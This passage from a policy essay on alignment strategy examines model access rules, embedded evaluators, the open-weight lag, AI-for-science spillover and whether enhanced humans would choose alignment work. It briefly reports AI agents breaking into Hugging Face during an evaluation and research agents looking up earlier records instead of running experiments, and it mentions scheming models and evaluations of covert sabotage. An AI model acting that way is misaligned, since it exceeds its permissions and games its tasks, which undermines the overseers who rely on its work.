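Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would give the full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers. Developers may also make a model decline certain tasks for the general public if the model could help someone build a biological weapon, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

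When companies set these rules, they consider whether a user might cause harm directly, but not whether the user works on alignment or capabilities. A bank's security team may therefore get a model before an alignment researcher at a university does, and a capabilities researcher at the developer has it before either of them. The refusals can also get in the way of safety research. For example, someone testing whether an agent would break out of a secure environment needs a model that won't refuse to try.

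Developers could make more use of access rules to help alignment. A developer could give its alignment researchers each new model first, or give outside alignment groups the same versions its own staff use. It could also stop capabilities teams from using a model until someone had examined it. Unlike a compute commitment, which affects how much labour each field gets, these rules would affect the quality of that labour.

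### Giving safety teams a month's head start

In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Wehner suggests that a company with a new model could use it for safety research for one month before using it to improve capabilities.

Capabilities teams would lose less than a month, because they could keep working with the previous model. If the new model makes their research g times as fast as the old one did, waiting 30 days costs them

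30 × (1 − 1/g) days

of work at the new pace. A model that makes them 10% faster would cost them about 3 days, and one that makes them twice as fast would cost them 15.

But capabilities teams would have to wait again for every new model. Anthropic finished three between July and October, or about one every six weeks. With eight models a year, each adding 10%, they would lose about 22 days a year. A company several months ahead of its rivals could lose that much time and stay ahead. A company three weeks ahead would lose its lead within about a year, unless its rivals followed the same rule.

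The rule's benefit to alignment is less obvious than its drawback, because alignment teams would get the model on the same day without it. Excluding capabilities teams slows capabilities research slightly and may free some of the chips that would have run the new model for that work, but it doesn't by itself speed up alignment research. To do that, the company would have to assign those chips to alignment or release the model to its alignment teams earlier than it otherwise would.

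The month might be most useful for examining the model itself. A model can cause trouble while only its developer is using it, though companies often describe testing as something they do before a public release. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation. A month of restricted use would give safety teams time to look for dangerous behaviour before the company set thousands of copies to work on the next model. If the model were scheming, they might find out before it could influence its successor's training.

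A month is long enough for a lot of experimental work. Chen and colleagues' agents had at most 48 hours for each fault, so a team could complete 15 such runs in a row. But a month is far too short for the serial research that Soares describes.

The head start would matter more if a new model sped up research a great deal. If a model made capabilities research ten times as fast, a company that waited a month to use it would give up nine months of progress at the old pace. The rule would then hold back capabilities far more than it does today, but the company would also have far more to gain by breaking it.

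No frontier developer appears to have adopted Wehner's rule, and a company that did would have to enforce it on its own staff. The people who build a model have to use it, since they test it throughout training. Managers would also have to decide whether fixing a bug in the training software counted as safety or capabilities work. The computing records that Dean and Larsen propose would help an auditor check who had used the model and for what, but the auditor would need to work inside the company, with access to the records and to the people who could explain them.

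### What outside alignment researchers can get

Most alignment researchers outside the frontier developers have to use models that are open-weight or already on sale. For its 2026 fellowship, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week, mentoring from its staff and about $15,000 a month for compute. But it told applicants that they would mainly use open-weight models and publicly available services, and it didn't promise access to its strongest internal models.

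Researchers can also apply for credits to spend on a company's models. Anthropic offers them for safety research, and OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid in model fees, $1,000 buys 250 hours of an agent's work, which is as much as the 30,000 agents Anthropic had running in August would do in 30 seconds.

A few organisations get models before release. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they examined how well the model could work on its own for long periods, deceive people, evade oversight, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. Such testing lets outsiders study a model, but they usually can't use it for their own alignment research. METR has somewhat more freedom. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR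 takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In a September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development, Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman promised later that month that OpenAI would do the same. These embedded evaluators would have much closer access, roughly that of an employee. They could watch a model during training, question staff and check whether the company kept its safety commitments.

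On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledged that nobody had set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

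The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

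On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the company can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

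OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues the terms fall well short of Altman's promise.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
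| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological risks in the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can interview |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
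| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

According to Mowshowitz, the evaluators at OpenAI can't read its internal Slack messages, and none of them is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. They therefore couldn't enforce a safety-first month there. METR has a better chance of enforcing one at Anthropic, because its agreement with Anthropic covers the company's practices and gives METR access to internal systems.

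Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, objecting that OpenAI often approves both the individual members of the evaluators' teams and the staff they may speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason for caution about its tone, but Apollo's announcement confirms that OpenAI selects those staff. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, evaluators can get model checkpoints, source code and training data if they need them for their work, which is much more than an ordinary customer gets. OpenAI also describes these agreements as a first phase.

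OpenAI's employees may be wary of talking to outsiders even when the rules allow it. In October, the company dismissed three safety researchers. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and disputed Balesni's claim that staff were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but evaluators depend on staff who are willing to tell them what the documents omit.

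Companies do have a good reason to keep some information secret. As McCandlish argued in defence of Anthropic's redactions, releasing it could help other developers go faster. The same problem would arise if Anthropic gave hundreds of outside alignment researchers its best internal model. The researchers could do more alignment research, but each might take training methods or other ideas to a rival.

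So far, embedded evaluation has added much more scrutiny than research labour. Six people can find a flaw in a company's safety tests, but they can't do the work of a large alignment team. Goodfire comes closest to adding labour, since its researchers will help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour during training.

### The gatekeepers' conflict of interest

The companies that control access to the strongest models are also the largest employers of capabilities researchers. Restricting outsiders' use can protect their main business, but any restriction on internal use slows it. A company that keeps a model in house for security reasons also gives its capabilities teams a tool that no competitor has. If only about 12% of the company's compute for AI-driven research goes to safety, as at Anthropic in July, most of the model's research work will go to capabilities.

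The conflict extends to the choice of evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that the two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they evaluate. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

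Defenders of restricted access can reply that a few gatekeepers are much easier to hold to rules than many. Executives of only six companies signed the White House accord of 29 September, in which they pledged to work with independent evaluators. A government could station inspectors at six companies and require each to let safety teams use new models first. It couldn't do this with everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, and nobody can take back the copies. Access to enhancement would also be harder to control this way, because it would depend on the choices of many families and clinics.

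This is a good argument for passing a law while there are still few gatekeepers, but a weaker defence of the present arrangement. The accord is voluntary, and the companies still choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms. A few companies can also agree to resist a rule that would cost all of them money.

### How long a restriction can last

Open-weight models limit how long a company can reserve an ability for chosen users. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

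To calculate the lag, Epoch took the strongest open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date on which the best closed model wasn't clearly better. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of many recalculations, each using a random sample of the benchmark results. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

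The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although faults at the outside services that run open-weight models may have lowered the models' scores on private tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months in October 2026.

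An individual model can also stay ahead of open-weight models for longer than the average lag suggests. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 150.0 on Epoch's index. The first open-weight model to score higher appears to have been Kimi K2.6, released more than eight months later, in April 2026, by the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 151.6. Epoch's method gives a shorter lag because closed models barely improved in the three months after GPT-5, and Epoch counts from the end of that period.

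A rule that limits a released model's abilities to chosen users will therefore probably stop working after about four to eight months. Wehner's month fits easily within that time. A rule that kept a model from capabilities researchers for a year would probably be ineffective for the last few months, because they could then use an open-weight model of similar strength.

Rival frontier developers may catch up even sooner, and they do much of the world's capabilities research. If one company adopts a safety-first rule and its nearest rival is six weeks behind, the rival's capabilities teams could have an equally strong model within six weeks. If all the frontier developers agreed to the rule, safety researchers' head start could last until open-weight models caught up.

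Alignment researchers benefit when open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Paying customers can send Astra questions and read its answers, but they can't inspect its parameters. Researchers can trace how an open-weight model reached an answer, deliberately train a fault into it, and test whether a proposed repair works, all without a developer's permission.

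## Does AI-for-science funding feed general capabilities?

Governments and charities also fund AI systems that read papers, design experiments and analyse data, mostly in biology, chemistry and physics. But an AI that can plan a chemistry experiment may also be able to plan a machine-learning experiment, so money meant for science could speed up capabilities research too.

### The main programmes

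The largest programme is the US Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) directs the Department of Energy to combine government data, supercomputers and robotic laboratories on one platform. The department will also train large models for particular scientific fields and build agents to test hypotheses and automate research. Some of the spillover into general capabilities is deliberate, because the order also calls for a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization".

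By late November 2026, around 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies had promised another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The Department of Energy's own grants are much smaller, totaling $434 million for 297 grants in the first year, according to UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that a lack of money is limiting it. He has also disputed reports that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief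 Takes Stock One Year In*).

The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) sets aside up to £137 million between 2026 and 2030. It concentrates on medical research, engineering biology, materials, fusion and quantum technology, and its first goal is to develop trial-ready drugs within 100 days by 2030. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, spends about £10 million a year on AI-enabled science. ARIA's *AI Scientist* lists 12 projects that share £6 million over nine months to test whether AI can plan and run real experiments. Each team must try one problem its system should solve and another it will probably struggle with.

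In November 2025, the European Commission launched a €107 million pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which is meant to give European scientists shared access to computing power, data and expertise. Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, runs a $148 million programme that trains postdoctoral scientists to use AI.

### A protein model and a research agent

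Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which researchers had submitted 172,816 structures by 2020. AlphaFold has now produced more than 200 million predictions, but it can't read a paper, write a program or choose an experiment, so a capabilities team would have little use for it. DeepMind built it partly by adapting the transformer's methods to proteins, so it drew heavily on general AI research.

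FutureHouse, a San Francisco nonprofit partly funded by Eric Schmidt, builds agents for much more of the research process. Its commercial offshoot, Edison Scientific, released an agent called Kosmos in November 2025. Given a dataset and a goal, Kosmos works for up to 12 hours. Edison reported that Kosmos reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code in a typical run. The company also published findings from Kosmos in neuroscience, genetics and materials science. If the dataset came from experiments on language models, Kosmos would be doing machine-learning research.

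The general agent contributes more to general capabilities, because most of its skills don't depend on the subject. But Edison and similar companies rely heavily on language models that frontier developers have already trained. They mainly add the software that lets a model search, run code and keep track of its findings.

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) suggests that this software may matter less than the model. It describes a simple research agent named Albert, which had to mix 40 imaginary compounds into the best possible material while paying for every test. ARIA ran each version 50 times. Letting Albert write its own programs or remember strategies from earlier runs helped surprisingly little. If the same is true of real research, companies that build scientific agents benefit much more from frontier developers' work than they contribute to it. However,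 the instruments were simulated, and ARIA calls the experiments imperfect.

Spillover could be much larger when a company also trains the model. Periodic Labs, a start-up founded by former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, wants AI to learn from experiments in automated laboratories. A physical experiment can provide a score for an idea that no human reviewer could judge reliably. A model that learns to choose good experiments this way might also become a better researcher in other fields, though it is unknown how much of the skill would carry over to machine learning.

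### Five ways the money could spill over

Computing power is the easiest channel to document. The Department of Energy (2026) is working with Oracle and Nvidia on two supercomputers for Genesis, and the larger, Solstice, is due to have 100,000 Nvidia chips. In Britain, the government offers single science projects up to 1.4 million chip-hours over two weeks, but only for its science missions. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, a general-purpose model released in December 2024, so the largest British award equals about half of that training run. Under a separate, less restricted scheme, the UK government promises up to £250 million of computing for researchers and start-ups, partly so they can train new AI models (*AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*).

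However, giving chips to scientists may slow capabilities research slightly as long as chips are scarce, because nobody else can use them at the same time. The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge* says it is unclear how companies will set aside the computing they promised to Genesis when other customers will pay high prices for it.

Frontier developers already use benchmarks from science funders. In 2024, FutureHouse released LAB-Bench, a benchmark of more than 2,400 questions about practical biology research. When Anthropic began marketing Claude to life scientists in October 2025, it advertised that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0.83 on the questions about laboratory protocols, compared with 0.79 for people. The advertisement doesn't prove that Anthropic trained Claude to improve the score. Anthropic also uses parts of LAB-Bench in safety testing, to check whether its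 models could help someone make a biological weapon.

Most scientific datasets are less useful outside their field. For example, Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory produced Open Molecules 2025, a collection of over 100 million molecular calculations. It helps researchers train chemistry models, but it wouldn't make a coding agent much better.

Trained people can move more freely. The UK wants to start training at least 1,000 doctoral researchers in AI for science within five years. UA.News reports that the US Department of Energy plans a fellowship for 100 PhD candidates from 2027, with internships at a national laboratory and a private company. That fellowship hasn't begun, so nobody knows yet where its graduates will go. One researcher, Liam Fedus, has moved in the opposite direction. He led the OpenAI team that refined models after their initial training, and left in 2025 to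 co-found Periodic Labs.

Even if all 1,100 trainees left science, only about 22 would have to choose alignment for it to grow by the same proportion as capabilities. This assumes the earlier invented figures of 1,000 alignment researchers and 50,000 capabilities researchers.

Public money also pays directly for reusable agents. Edison Scientific and Lila Sciences, which both want to automate scientific discovery, have ARIA grants. Lila is also a partner in a Genesis project on semiconductors, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Smaller grants can produce general tools too. Encode's *William Bolton* describes a fellow in an ARIA-backed scheme who built a research tool and a benchmark for agents that work on clinical trials.

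Two Genesis projects come closer to capabilities research, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. Argonne National Laboratory will use AI to write, speed up and check supercomputer software. Fermilab wants to cut chip design time from months to minutes. Its chips are for extreme cold and radiation, but similar methods might help companies design AI chips. The Department of Energy announced both grants in October 2026, so it is too early to know whether AI companies will use the results.

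The fifth channel is agreements with frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among 24 organisations that signed memorandums with the Department of Energy in December 2025, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. In October 2026, OpenAI pledged $200 million in AI tools and computing, and Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*.

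These pledges send resources from developers to scientists, so they don't subsidize capabilities research, but the companies do benefit. Everglade's *The Genesis Mission* explains that members of the mission's industry consortium can get access to shared data, facilities and expertise through project agreements. Scientists working on hard problems also give developers unusually good feedback about where their models fail. The project agreements determine whether developers can use that feedback to train their general models. Trump's order requires rules for sharing data and models but leaves the terms to the Energy Secretary.

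### Is public money large enough to matter?

These budgets are tiny compared with private spending on AI. The table shows how many hours Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would together take to invest the same amounts, based on the $725 billion they planned to invest in 2026 and approximate exchange rates.

| Funding | Amount | Equivalent capital spending by the four companies |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis: all federal commitments | Over $5 billion | 60 hours |
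| Genesis: company pledges | $2.5 billion | 30 hours |
| Genesis: Department of Energy's first-year grants | $434 million | 5 hours |
| UK AI for Science Strategy, 2026–2030 | Up to £137 million | 2 hours |
| RAISE pilot | €107 million | 1.5 hours |
| ARIA's AI-enabled science, per year | About £10 million | 10 minutes |

Much of the companies' spending has nothing to do with research, but private investors also outspend governments on general scientific agents. By November 2025, Lila, Periodic, and FutureHouse with Edison had together raised almost $1 billion, more than five times the UK's budget. The UK government says frontier developers are racing to build such agents. Its funding therefore probably has little effect on when the agents arrive. It can make more difference to public datasets and specialised laboratories, which companies have less reason to pay for and which contribute less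 to general capabilities.

The same sums are large compared with alignment funding. The Department of Energy's first-year grants are about 12 times the size of the UK's £27 million Alignment Project. Spending a small part of a science programme's budget on alignment could therefore help alignment a lot.

Suppose that 20% of the $434 million helps capabilities as much as direct spending would, and that a dollar buys the same amount of research in either field. On the invented figures above, capabilities research is 50 times the size of alignment research, so each dollar increases alignment research by a percentage 50 times as large. Spending $1.7 million on alignment, or 0.4% of the total, would therefore keep the two fields growing at the same rate. This spending wouldn't restore any time lost to faster capabilities research, but the loss would be very small.

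The political effects of Genesis may matter more than its budget. Gil told Congress in December 2025 that the only way he could see the mission failing was by moving too slowly, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. More than 15 federal agencies now have plans that rely on better AI, and many of their scientists will use computing donated by frontier developers. These agencies and scientists could lose out if the government restricted those developers, which may make a slowdown harder to negotiate. This is speculative, since the Trump administration opposed strict AI rules anyway.

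### What alignment and enhancement could gain

Some science funders already pay for alignment research. ARIA's *AI in Science* includes AI safety among the areas its £10 million a year supports, but doesn't give a figure for each area. ARIA (2024) was also planning an £18 million grant for a new organisation that would develop AI with provable safety guarantees. It announced a "pivot" in its Safeguarded AI programme in November 2025, so the plan isn't evidence that the money was spent. Schmidt Sciences awarded $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in early 2025, but its programme for postdoctoral scientists is almost 15 times as large.

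Better ways to evaluate scientific agents could help alignment too. In another experiment, ARIA put Albert in five virtual worlds, each with about five invented laws of nature, and gave it up to 24 hours to discover them. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five laws in the chemistry world, but no more than three in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, and ARIA had to block their access.

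Because ARIA wrote the rules, it knows when a convincing theory is false. Alignment researchers could use similar worlds to measure how often human reviewers accept an AI's wrong conclusions, and which kinds of help make reviewers more accurate. Bowkis and colleagues worry about these errors. Researchers still wouldn't learn from a virtual world how to judge an argument about superintelligence.

Evaluations of real scientific work also show that agents need more supervision when they interpret evidence. Independent scientists who checked statements from Kosmos's reports judged about 79% of them accurate overall, but only 58% of those that combined evidence into an interpretation. Agents may therefore be less reliable for alignment, where much of the important work is interpretation.

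Faster progress in biology could help enhancement. Genesis is funding tools to design enzymes, the type of molecule that gene editors use to cut or change DNA. An ARIA project aims to find better ways of getting DNA into cells, although the organisation behind it, Cultivarium, works mainly with microbes. Neither project aims to raise intelligence, but advances in editing and cell biology often turn out to have other uses.

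If a general research agent sped up both biology and AI capabilities, dangerous AI might arrive before enhanced children were old enough to help with alignment. A specialised biology model could bring enhancement forward while speeding up capabilities less, which would leave more time for those children to grow up.

### Conditions that could shift the balance

The simplest way for a funder to improve the balance would be to reserve a share of its budget for alignment. Even 1% of the Department of Energy's first-year grants would be $4.3 million, more than the break-even amount in the earlier example. Trump's order does not require this. Its conditions for outside partners cover security, user vetting, intellectual property and compliance with export controls.

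Funders could also prefer a specialised system whenever one would be enough. The UK strategy partly does the opposite, because one of its two objectives is to build national capacity in general-purpose AI science tools and automated laboratories. The government can reasonably argue that one general tool can help many fields, but that breadth also makes the tool useful for capabilities research.

ARIA keeps the details of Albert's virtual worlds secret so that they don't enter the training data of frontier models. ARIA does this to keep the test valid, but the secrecy also stops developers from training on the tasks. Other funders could require the same secrecy for benchmarks that measure general research ability. They would have to let trusted outsiders check the tests, because secret benchmarks are harder to correct.

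Agreements with developers could forbid them from training general models on scientists' questions, data and corrections. Genesis already needs data-use agreements, so it could add this clause without creating a new system. Developers might then donate less computing. Some grant rules currently increase companies' involvement. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reports that large teams had to include a private partner to apply for a share of $293 million.

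Training programmes could change at almost no cost. For example, the Department of Energy could let its fellows spend their second internship at an alignment nonprofit or a government safety institute instead of at a company.

Rules about supervision would change the balance less. ARIA's *AI Scientist* call asked applicants how much people would be involved in their experiments, and the UK plans a framework for using AI scientists safely, including in biology. Such rules can prevent accidents and misuse during a project, but they don't stop someone from using the finished agent for capabilities research.

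## Would people with enhanced intelligence choose alignment work?

Unlike AI agents, enhanced people would choose their own careers. Nobody has yet observed those choices, so the closest evidence comes from people with naturally exceptional ability.

### What exceptional children grow up to do

*Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) followed up the 320 Americans mentioned earlier whose childhood test scores put them in the top one in 10,000, which would be an IQ of about 156 or higher. The 253 boys and 67 girls took a university entrance test before they were 13, between 1980 and 1983. The researchers surveyed them at about 33 and looked up their jobs and achievements online at about 38.

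By then they worked in many prestigious professions. Ninety had advanced STEM degrees, 117 had produced software or patents, and 36 had tenure at a university. There were also 19 doctors, 14 lawyers and 14 company founders. One was a gunnery sergeant in the Marines, one traded for automated trading firms, and one advised the US president on national policy.

Most participants could have succeeded in many fields. Each had qualified on either mathematical or verbal reasoning, and even their weaker score was nearly always in the top 1%. Still, those stronger in mathematics than in verbal reasoning tended to go into science and engineering, while those with the opposite profile tended to go into the arts and humanities. An enhancement method that raised mathematical ability most might therefore produce people who lean toward technical work, which includes both alignment and capabilities research.

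Interests and values matter too. In *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* (2019), McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow followed 714 people who were starting graduate degrees in leading American science and engineering departments in 1992. Twenty-five years later, those who had become leaders in their fields differed from the rest in interests, values and personality. Selecting or editing embryos for intelligence wouldn't directly set any of these.

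Opportunity also affects what people do with their ability. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé studied about 4,700 teenagers who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers later in life. But only about 22% of the contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics, and those from low-income countries published about a third fewer papers than contestants from rich countries who had the same score.

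Agarwal and Gaulé tracked careers in mathematics, so their figures don't show how many contestants joined AI companies or trading firms. Medallists have gone into both alignment and capabilities. Noam Shazeer, who got a perfect score at the 1994 Olympiad, was one of the eight researchers behind the transformer. Paul Christiano, who won a silver medal in 2008, worked on human feedback and then on theoretical alignment research. Trading firms want the same people. One of them, XTX Markets, set up a $10 million prize fund in 2023 for AI that can win an Olympiad gold medal, which is a way of paying for capabilities research.

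The American group chose their careers when almost nobody could earn a living from alignment research, so their choices are weak evidence of how many would take it up today. But much can depend on a few individuals. Three people produced nearly 44% of the group's software contributions, and seven received more than 77% of its grant money.

If enhanced researchers were equally uneven, the number who chose alignment would poorly predict how much alignment research benefited. Suppose 100 enhanced people go into AI research and each has a 2% chance of choosing alignment. There is a 13% chance that none chooses alignment, and a 98% chance that the most gifted one works on capabilities.

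### Alignment's share of today's researchers

Enhanced people pass the break-even test if those who enter AI research choose alignment at a higher rate than today's AI researchers do. Those who become surgeons or bankers don't affect the result. Nobody has a reliable figure for today's rate, but there are several partial counts.

| What is counted | Date | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| AI research papers worldwide | Up to 2022 | 2% |
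| AI research papers by American authors | 2017–2021 | 5% |
| Full-time researchers, if 15,000 to 50,000 people work on capabilities | 2025 | 1.2 to 3.8% |
| Staff at four frontier developers | March 2026 | 3.4% |

The figures for papers come from Georgetown University researchers, as reported in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. Their broad definition of safety includes work on bias, so alignment's share was smaller than safety's.

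The third row is based on Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, which says that about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic AI risks when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018, and six times as many did by 2025, which is growth of about 29% a year. Counts like this tend to miss academics and company staff who do safety research under another name. The range for capabilities researchers is only an assumption, because it is even less clear whom to count.

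For the last row, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The first three companies said the estimate was too low but wouldn't provide their own. The 11,000 include people in sales and administration. If only half of the employees are researchers or engineers, safety staff make up about 7% of the technical staff, double their share of all employees. But the 373 include people who work on security or on protecting users' mental health, which isn't alignment research.

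Today's alignment share is therefore probably between 1% and 7%, which makes the break-even test fairly easy to pass. In the race model, however, passing it isn't enough to finish alignment first.

### Pay, status and interesting puzzles

Capabilities research can pay very well. In August 2025, the New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old AI researcher, about $250 million over four years. That year, the UK AI Security Institute advertised research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. Hardly anyone gets an offer like Deitke's, but strongly enhanced people would be obvious candidates. The pay gap is much smaller for alignment researchers at frontier developers, so pay may affect which employer enhanced people choose more than which field.

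In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen guesses that AI research would also attract very smart people because it offers plenty of ambitious technical puzzles that they can work on with a computer and without much help. Large-scale AI development brings prestige, and he expects the companies doing it to recruit enhanced people more effectively than most other employers. Society rarely rewards work like alignment research, which mostly benefits other people far in the future.

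He also notes that people have kept joining the large AI projects even though warnings about the danger are now common. He concludes that enhanced children who grow up hearing about both the danger and the salaries might do the same.

Alignment has puzzles too, and MIRI considers them harder than those in capabilities research. That difficulty could appeal to people who find ordinary research easy. But capabilities research gives much quicker feedback, which even a very patient person might prefer.

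Many people already want to work on alignment. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, have risen about 20-fold in three years. Getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. The field has a greater shortage of experienced people to supervise newcomers, and of paid positions for them, than of volunteers.

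If alignment has a fixed number of paid positions, an enhanced applicant takes one from somebody else, who may then go into capabilities research. Alignment gets a better researcher, but the number of researchers stays the same. By contrast, companies with billions to invest can create more capabilities jobs. Enhanced people would still help alignment grow if they could soon supervise others, or if their reputation attracted new funding.

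### Worried people who keep building

Understanding the danger doesn't necessarily stop people from working on capabilities. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

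In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories that day. The copy has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounts for 533 of the entries, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories a few days later, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Some of the signatories work on safety, so the letter doesn't show how many people want a slower pace while personally speeding things up. People who do both aren't necessarily hypocrites. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they acknowledge that no company can risk slowing down alone. Someone who expects a rival to continue can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still keep doing their job. An enhanced employee would face the same choice and would have more to offer the employer.

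A few people have left their jobs. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, accusing it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. Supporters of enhancement hope for refusals like these, but there are very few known cases compared with the number of people who signed the letter, and people who resign from capabilities jobs don't necessarily become alignment researchers.

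Some of the people who took the danger most seriously responded by starting AI companies. Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI partly because they thought Google's purchase of DeepMind gave one company too much control over AI. Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic as a more safety-focused company. Sutskever, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company has raised $8 billion and intends to advance AI capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them.

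Sutskever's company is one of 29 new AI laboratories that together raised $23 billion in two years. An enhanced person might well reason, as these founders did, that someone will build superintelligence and it should be someone careful. Their ability would also give them unusually good reason to believe they could do it better than anyone else.

### Would smarter people refuse to build it?

Benson-Tilsen thinks that sufficiently smart people would see the danger more clearly. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he points out that even most leaders of capabilities research don't want everyone to die, and argues that they would stop if they really understood that their work would lead to this.

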